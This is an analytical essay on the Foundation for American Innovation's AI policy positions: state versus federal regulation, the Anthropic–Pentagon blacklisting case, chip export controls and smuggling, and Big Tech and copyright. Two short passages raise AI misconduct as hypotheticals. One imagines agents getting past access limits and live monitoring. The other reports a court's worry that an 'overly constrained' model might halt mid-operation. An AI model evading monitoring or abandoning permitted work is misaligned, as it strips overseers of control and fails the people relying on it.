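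The Trump administration uses the same words much more broadly. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition. That usage includes even spam filters. Hammond asked this administration and its successors not to lump ordinary algorithms together with frontier systems.

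The distinction would matter in a statute. If Congress required safety tests for "super intelligence" in the administration's sense, it would either burden the makers of spam filters or write tests too weak to do anything about frontier models. Hammond's definition is also a problem, because he does not say how far a system must exceed experts, or at how many things. He also blurred his distinction with a joke browser extension, released by FAI, that changes "AI" to "SI" on every web page, including pages about chess engines.

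James Pethokoukis's charge of "techno-panic", made against calls to ban superintelligence, could also apply to some of Hammond's warnings. Hammond's announcement calls the territory ahead "exciting, dangerous, and truly uncharted" but gives little evidence for how soon machines will surpass people at everything. He has a reasonable answer on policy, since disclosure, testing and whistleblower rules would not by themselves stop anyone from releasing a product. Libertarians can reply that modest rules grow into stricter ones. The Senate talks included a power to block releases only six months after Hammond complained that the White House wanted no testing requirements at all.

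Populists think such measures are too weak because a company can publish its safety tests and still release a dangerous model. The Trump allies who signed the Humans First letter in May wanted the government to approve the most powerful models before release. Bannon has since found common ground with Senator Bernie Sanders. The Center for Data Innovation, which opposes their alliance, expects it to seek pauses in AI development and moratoriums on new data centers.

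One objection to the populist plan is that a government with power over AI models may use it against companies it dislikes. What had happened to Anthropic had already made this a practical question for FAI's fellows.

### The Anthropic case

Anthropic's contract to supply its Claude models to the Department of War barred the military from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes and set a deadline of February 27. Anthropic refused, despite the department's threat to either invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defense, or declare the company a "supply-chain risk", which would force other contractors to remove its products from their operations.

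FAI published its fellows' reactions in *FAI Experts* (2026) on the day of the deadline. Ball called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as too valuable to lose. He pointed out that the government had signed a contract containing both restrictions. He said that taking control of the model would be "the quasi-nationalization of a frontier lab", and described the demands as "the strictest regulations of AI being considered by any government on Earth". Hammond saw a lack of trust on both sides. FAI itself was milder, warning that either penalty would threaten American leadership in AI and urging the two sides to find a way out of the dispute.

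Ball's charge of contradiction is weaker than it sounds. He also said that Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks and that the department had no backup. A sole supplier that might refuse service is both valuable and risky. The risk gives the department a reason to find a second supplier, but it does not obviously justify making every other contractor drop the first.

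In March the department designated Anthropic a risk under two separate laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. Tim Hwang and Sam Roland of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a brief in the federal appeals court in Washington on March 11. Before excluding a supplier, the department must consult internally, give the company notice and a chance to respond, make written findings and notify Congress. It must also find that no less intrusive measure would do. *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) argues mainly that the record did not show that the department had followed this procedure. Hwang and Roland asked the court to pause the designation while preserving the department's lawful power to exclude risky suppliers.

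The right split over the case. Free-market groups mostly sided with Anthropic. The Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's foundation filed its own brief in June. The America First Policy Institute backed the government. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O’Neill (2026) summarized its view that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the United States. Because nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the army fights, that argument can appeal to populists who distrust Silicon Valley.

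The courts also split over the designations. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend one of them, an initial loss for FAI's side. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down the other on August 27. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, and noted that the department had kept seeking work with the company afterward, which was hard to reconcile with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

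A month later the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had acted reasonably, because an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court to review the ruling.

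The ruling left Anthropic shut out of military contracts, an outcome FAI had argued against. FAI lists Anthropic as a supporter, but Cato and others made a similar case. Hammond praised the administration's AI framework but also criticized the administration, finding "some irony" in the White House asking Congress to stop the government from coercing technology companies the same week it was in court with Anthropic.

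The case supports both sides of the argument over government approval of AI models. A government that can blacklist a company for its contract terms could also abuse an approval power. But no approval law existed, and the department used procurement law instead, so refusing to pass AI regulation did not protect Anthropic from political pressure. A statute with clear standards and prompt court review might have protected it better.

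### What voters want

Polls suggest that most Republicans are closer to the populists than to a16z on regulation. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, about four in five Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But the question did not cover preemption or any tradeoff besides slower development, and a voter can support safety rules in general and still want one national standard.

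In the 2026 midterms, Leading the Future campaigned for candidates who favored light regulation. Its main rival, Public First, received $20 million from Anthropic and supported candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races, and its candidates lost all three.

That result is embarrassing for a network with so much money, but it is weak evidence of what voters think of AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and in a wave of that size close races depend on the national mood, whoever advertises in them. Smith notes that AI was also rarely the main issue. To isolate the effect of the money, researchers would need to show the ads to randomly chosen voters or compare similar districts with and without the spending, and three races are too few for that comparison.

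### What would settle the argument

State AI laws are the best test of the libertarian case. If startups leave California and New York or hold back products there because of these laws, while companies elsewhere have no more accidents, then Thierer and Chilson have a strong argument for overriding the laws. If companies can comply cheaply, and the required disclosures reveal problems they would have hidden, Hammond's argument for a national version gets stronger.

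Judging how dangerous AI is requires different evidence. The government could repeatedly test whether access limits and live monitoring still stop skilled attackers as models improve. If these controls worked, FAI's proposals would look adequate. If agents kept getting past them, the populists would have better grounds for requiring approval before release. Years of powerful models with few serious incidents would favor the libertarians, provided that companies had to report incidents. Congress has not yet passed a federal reporting requirement.

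## China, chips and Big Tech

In 2022, before Washington began arguing about AI models, the Biden administration started requiring licenses to sell certain advanced chips to China. President Trump has since tightened these export controls and then loosened them. The loosening set his technology advisers against the China hawks in his party.

Companies train and run AI models on chips that perform huge numbers of calculations at once. Only a few firms can make them, and the special memory they need is also scarce, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A lab with more chips can train bigger models, run more experiments and serve more customers.

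China is shorter of chips than of electricity. It added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in one year, but the Commerce Department estimated that SMIC, its state-backed chip foundry, could produce only 200,000 of Huawei's top AI chip. The manufacturer for Nvidia, the American market leader, planned to make more than ten million Nvidia chips in 2026. Samuel Hammond cited these figures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China*, a City Journal article from September 2025. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith estimated that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

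### Whether to sell

According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips matters more than limiting sales. Developers write software for a particular brand of chip, and moving it to another brand takes time and money. If Chinese firms keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei loses revenue and customers who would help it find and fix faults in its chips.

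Free-market groups add that export controls can backfire. Americans for Prosperity's *GAIN or Lose act?* cites research in which patenting in related technologies grew by 65.1 percent after export restrictions, but patents are a poor guide to what SMIC can manufacture. Outside the right, Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) also argues that controls can be counterproductive.

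China hawks reply that Beijing has already decided to replace American chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) pointed to reports that China was considering $70 billion in new incentives for its own chipmakers while limiting how many foreign chips state-funded data centers could buy. If Beijing reserves those customers for Huawei whatever Washington does, Nvidia cannot win them by selling more chips.

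Trump mostly sided with Sacks. He paused sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed himself after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him. Under an August deal, Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the Treasury 15 percent of their revenue from the sales. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that Trump had first asked for 20 percent. In December he approved the more capable H200 for a 25 percent share. A Townhall column, *Is Trump's Deal With China a Model for American Statecraft?*, praised the arrangement as statecraft in the national interest, though taking a share of the revenue does not reduce any risk the chips create.

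Hammond called the H20 decision misguided. Nvidia had designed the chip to fit under the 2023 limits, but its fast memory made it very good at inference, or running a model after training. Nvidia had at least 1.3 million H20s meant for China, enough to form the largest single block of inference chips in the country. He also argued that a chip becomes more valuable after the sale, because hardware that runs a chatbot today could later run an agent that does scientific research. This is a good objection to treating old chips as harmless, although newer models may also need newer chips.

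### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act as a compromise. A chipmaker that wanted a license to sell advanced AI chips to a "country of concern" would first have to offer them to American buyers. It could export whatever they did not want, as long as it did not offer the foreign buyer a better price. The term covered countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and countries that hosted those countries' military or intelligence bases. Sales to most allies would continue as before.

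The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill. Oren Cass of American Compass and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, urged senators in a letter to keep it there. They argued that chips for China use the same memory and packaging lines as chips for Americans, so exports make startups and universities wait longer for chips (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

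Nvidia denied that there was a queue. Cass and Carson quoted Huang telling investors, "Everything's sold out," but Nvidia later said he had been talking about cloud rentals, not chip sales. Cass and Carson also argued that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could satisfy American buyers and then export freely. But offering every batch around the country first would take time even if nobody wanted it. Still, Nvidia's claim that the H20 did not affect its other products is hard to square with the shared components and factories noted by Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

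Axios reported that Sacks led the effort to drop the measure, joined by the White House Office of Legislative Affairs. Officials called lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to ask them to oppose it. Congress left it out of the final defense bill that December.

Hammond had mentioned the bill favorably in September, but only as a way to limit the damage from a sale he opposed. He also suggested letting Nvidia export only the H20s it had already assembled. He was giving his own view, and nobody signed Cass's letter on behalf of FAI.

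A little of the bill's approach may have survived in January 2026, when the Commerce Department agreed to consider H200 licenses case by case, subject to security and supply requirements. Nvidia's order book could settle the dispute over scarcity by showing whether filling Chinese orders delays deliveries to American customers. If it does, Cass is right; otherwise, the bill would have added paperwork for little benefit.

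### Tracking chips and selling to allies

A ban also depends on enforcement, and Hammond wrote that the Commerce Department's export bureau had only 12 enforcement officers abroad, one of them covering all of Southeast Asia. He cited an estimate that smuggling supplied as much as 40 percent of China's AI training capacity in 2024, but the same study's median estimate of 10 percent is a better guide.

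His preferred remedy was the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would require exported high-end chips to have a way to verify their location. He made the case for it in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill lets manufacturers choose the method. One cheap option is to time signals sent between the chip and servers in known places. A signal in optical fiber covers about 125 miles per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within eight milliseconds, the signal took at most four each way, so the chip is within about 500 miles and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

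Hammond reported a median accuracy of about 60 miles, which is good enough to tell Malaysia from China but too coarse to tell Singapore from the data centers just across the Malaysian border. Nvidia objected that location checks are not foolproof. Hammond conceded that software methods are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argued that faking the location of thousands of chips at once would still be difficult. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that foreign customers might lose trust in American technology that reports back on them.

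Location checks cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a Malaysian data center while every chip stays where its license requires. The checks in Hammond's bill would detect smuggled chips but not this kind of rental.

In February 2026 FAI published *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, a plan for spreading American technology abroad. Its four writers came from the Carnegie Endowment, University College London and the research group GovAI, so it is not a statement of FAI's position. They want the government to help American firms sell chips, models and applications together to treaty allies and "swing states" in the Global South before China has a credible alternative. The government would organize companies into consortia, use diplomacy to find buyers and help finance projects in poorer countries. They doubt the market would do this unaided,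 since companies favor the most profitable markets.

This fits with Hammond's work better than it may seem. The writers share Sacks's belief that early customers tend to stay, but they apply it to countries that have less reason to leave than China does. Hammond called location checks essential to spreading American AI abroad, because a seller who can confirm where chips end up can safely sell more of them. Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, a version of the Chip Security Act, likewise opens with a declaration that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide.

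The two policies conflict when a promising customer is also a smuggling risk. An exporter might court countries like Indonesia and Brazil as swing states, but in November 2026 the Commerce Department named both as places from which chips were especially likely to be diverted.

### Chip policy at the end of 2026

The hawks gained ground in 2026. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, cited a February Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). The Senate unanimously passed another bill that Hammond supports, which would pay whistleblowers who expose illegal exports (Rocco, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

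Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The board reinstated him within weeks. In May 2025 he had told reporters that there was no evidence of any diversion, but on December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also promoted Nvidia's own system for locating its chips, though he warned that some customers and countries might refuse it.

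Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called Huang's support for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable". The White House was friendlier. Huang testified that Trump had phoned him twice while Huang was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered Nvidia's board access to officials who could reassure it about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the real question was why the government had let Nvidia profit at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

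The administration had already restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, data centers abroad need a license to use these chips if they provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, with an exception for American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Senate bills to tighten controls further, including one to track chips, were still pending, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

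Hawkishness about chips has not ruled out talking to Beijing. FAI welcomed a US-China hotline in October 2026.

Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips Trump approved. In the third quarter it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November that the company's forecast included no more of these sales. If the halt lasts, it will test Sacks's theory that American sales hold Huawei back. He will have been right if Huawei's output and its share of Chinese AI work start to grow faster. But if Huawei grows at the same pace because its factories are the bottleneck, the sales were simply giving China more computing power.

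### Big Tech at home

Populists who want to keep chips from China often want to restrain technology companies at home as well. They see a monopoly as unaccountable power, much like an unelected federal agency. A company that controls search or an app store can hide a competitor or a conservative publisher, and users have no comparable alternative. Libertarians answer that people choose these services because they are good and often free, that newcomers have displaced dominant companies before, and that officials can use antitrust law to punish companies they dislike.

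Each side can cite a court ruling. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, in a case the first Trump administration brought. In 2025 another judge found that Meta had no monopoly in social networking, partly because it now competes with TikTok.

Populists argue that child-safety rules address a problem families cannot easily solve individually. A father who keeps his daughter off an app that all her classmates use also cuts her off from them. Libertarians would still leave the choice to parents. They add that a website cannot check children's ages without checking everyone's, so adults may have to identify themselves to read lawful material.

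Some of FAI's fellows work on interoperability, which lets users and rival services connect across platforms. Email works this way, so a Gmail user can write to someone on Outlook, but people who leave Facebook lose their connections to friends there. If social networks had to exchange messages, a small rival could win users without first persuading their friends to move. FAI's Luke Hogg and Richard Reisman spoke at a 2026 conference on a related idea, "middleware", which is independent software that chooses and ranks what a person sees on a platform.

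FAI's technology team has also written about egress fees, which cloud companies charge customers for moving their data out. A high fee can keep a startup with its first provider even when a competitor is cheaper, much as having friends on a social network can keep a user there.

Interoperability would weaken the platforms, as populists want, without breaking up the companies, which libertarians oppose. But a dominant platform has little reason to open itself to rivals, so the policy usually needs a legal mandate, and libertarians object to that. Interoperability can also threaten privacy. Facebook once let outside apps collect information about users' friends, and the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million people that way. Useful evidence would show how many customers switch when leaving becomes easier and how much private data leaks as a result.

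FAI's Soham Mehta wrote the 2026 article "Toward a Federal Framework for Online Age Assurance". Age assurance includes both estimating someone's age and inspecting an identity document, and the choice of method greatly affects privacy. In December 2025, Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social networks. The ban's results should show how many children get around it, how many adults it wrongly blocks, and whether teenagers are better off.

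### Copyright and the charge of serving industry

FAI is further from the populists on copyright. Senator Josh Hawley has accused AI companies of stealing from authors, while FAI's Tim Hwang took Anthropic's side in *Bartz*. His "death knell" argument was about the size of potential class-action damages. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per willfully infringed work, so a class covering hundreds of thousands of books could expose a company to tens of billions of dollars. A company facing that sum may settle even if it thinks it would win. FAI says Hwang also warned of harm to AI investment, open-source developers and national security agencies that use AI.

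Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in September 2025, before the appeals court decided the question. Hwang was right about the pressure to settle, but the company survived. The class covered books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the trial judge had already ruled that training on books could be fair use (lawful copying without permission), so the case threatened AI training in general less than the brief's warnings suggest. And few authors could afford to sue alone over a share of about $3,000 per book.

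Market evidence would help with the wider dispute over training. Authors have the stronger case if AI products replace sales of the books they were trained on, or if companies can afford to license books. Hwang has the stronger case if sales hold up and licensing proves unworkable.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) says its newer legal project, Frontier Legal Defense, is meant to protect America's technological edge and promises that it will fight both incumbents and government overreach. Anthropic could count as an incumbent or a victim of overreach, depending on the case, so FAI's lawyers could oppose or defend the company while keeping that promise.

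The briefs give some support to critics on the left who portray FAI as an arm of the technology industry. Hammond's attacks on Nvidia are weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because FAI's listed supporters include Anthropic, whose chief executive openly supports export controls, and Amazon and Microsoft, which liked the revised GAIN AI Act. Reisman's 2025 article "How to Reclaim Social Media from Big Tech" is more persuasive evidence, because it challenges an industry that includes Meta, another supporter. A Frontier Legal Defense case against one of FAI's larger backers would be even stronger evidence.
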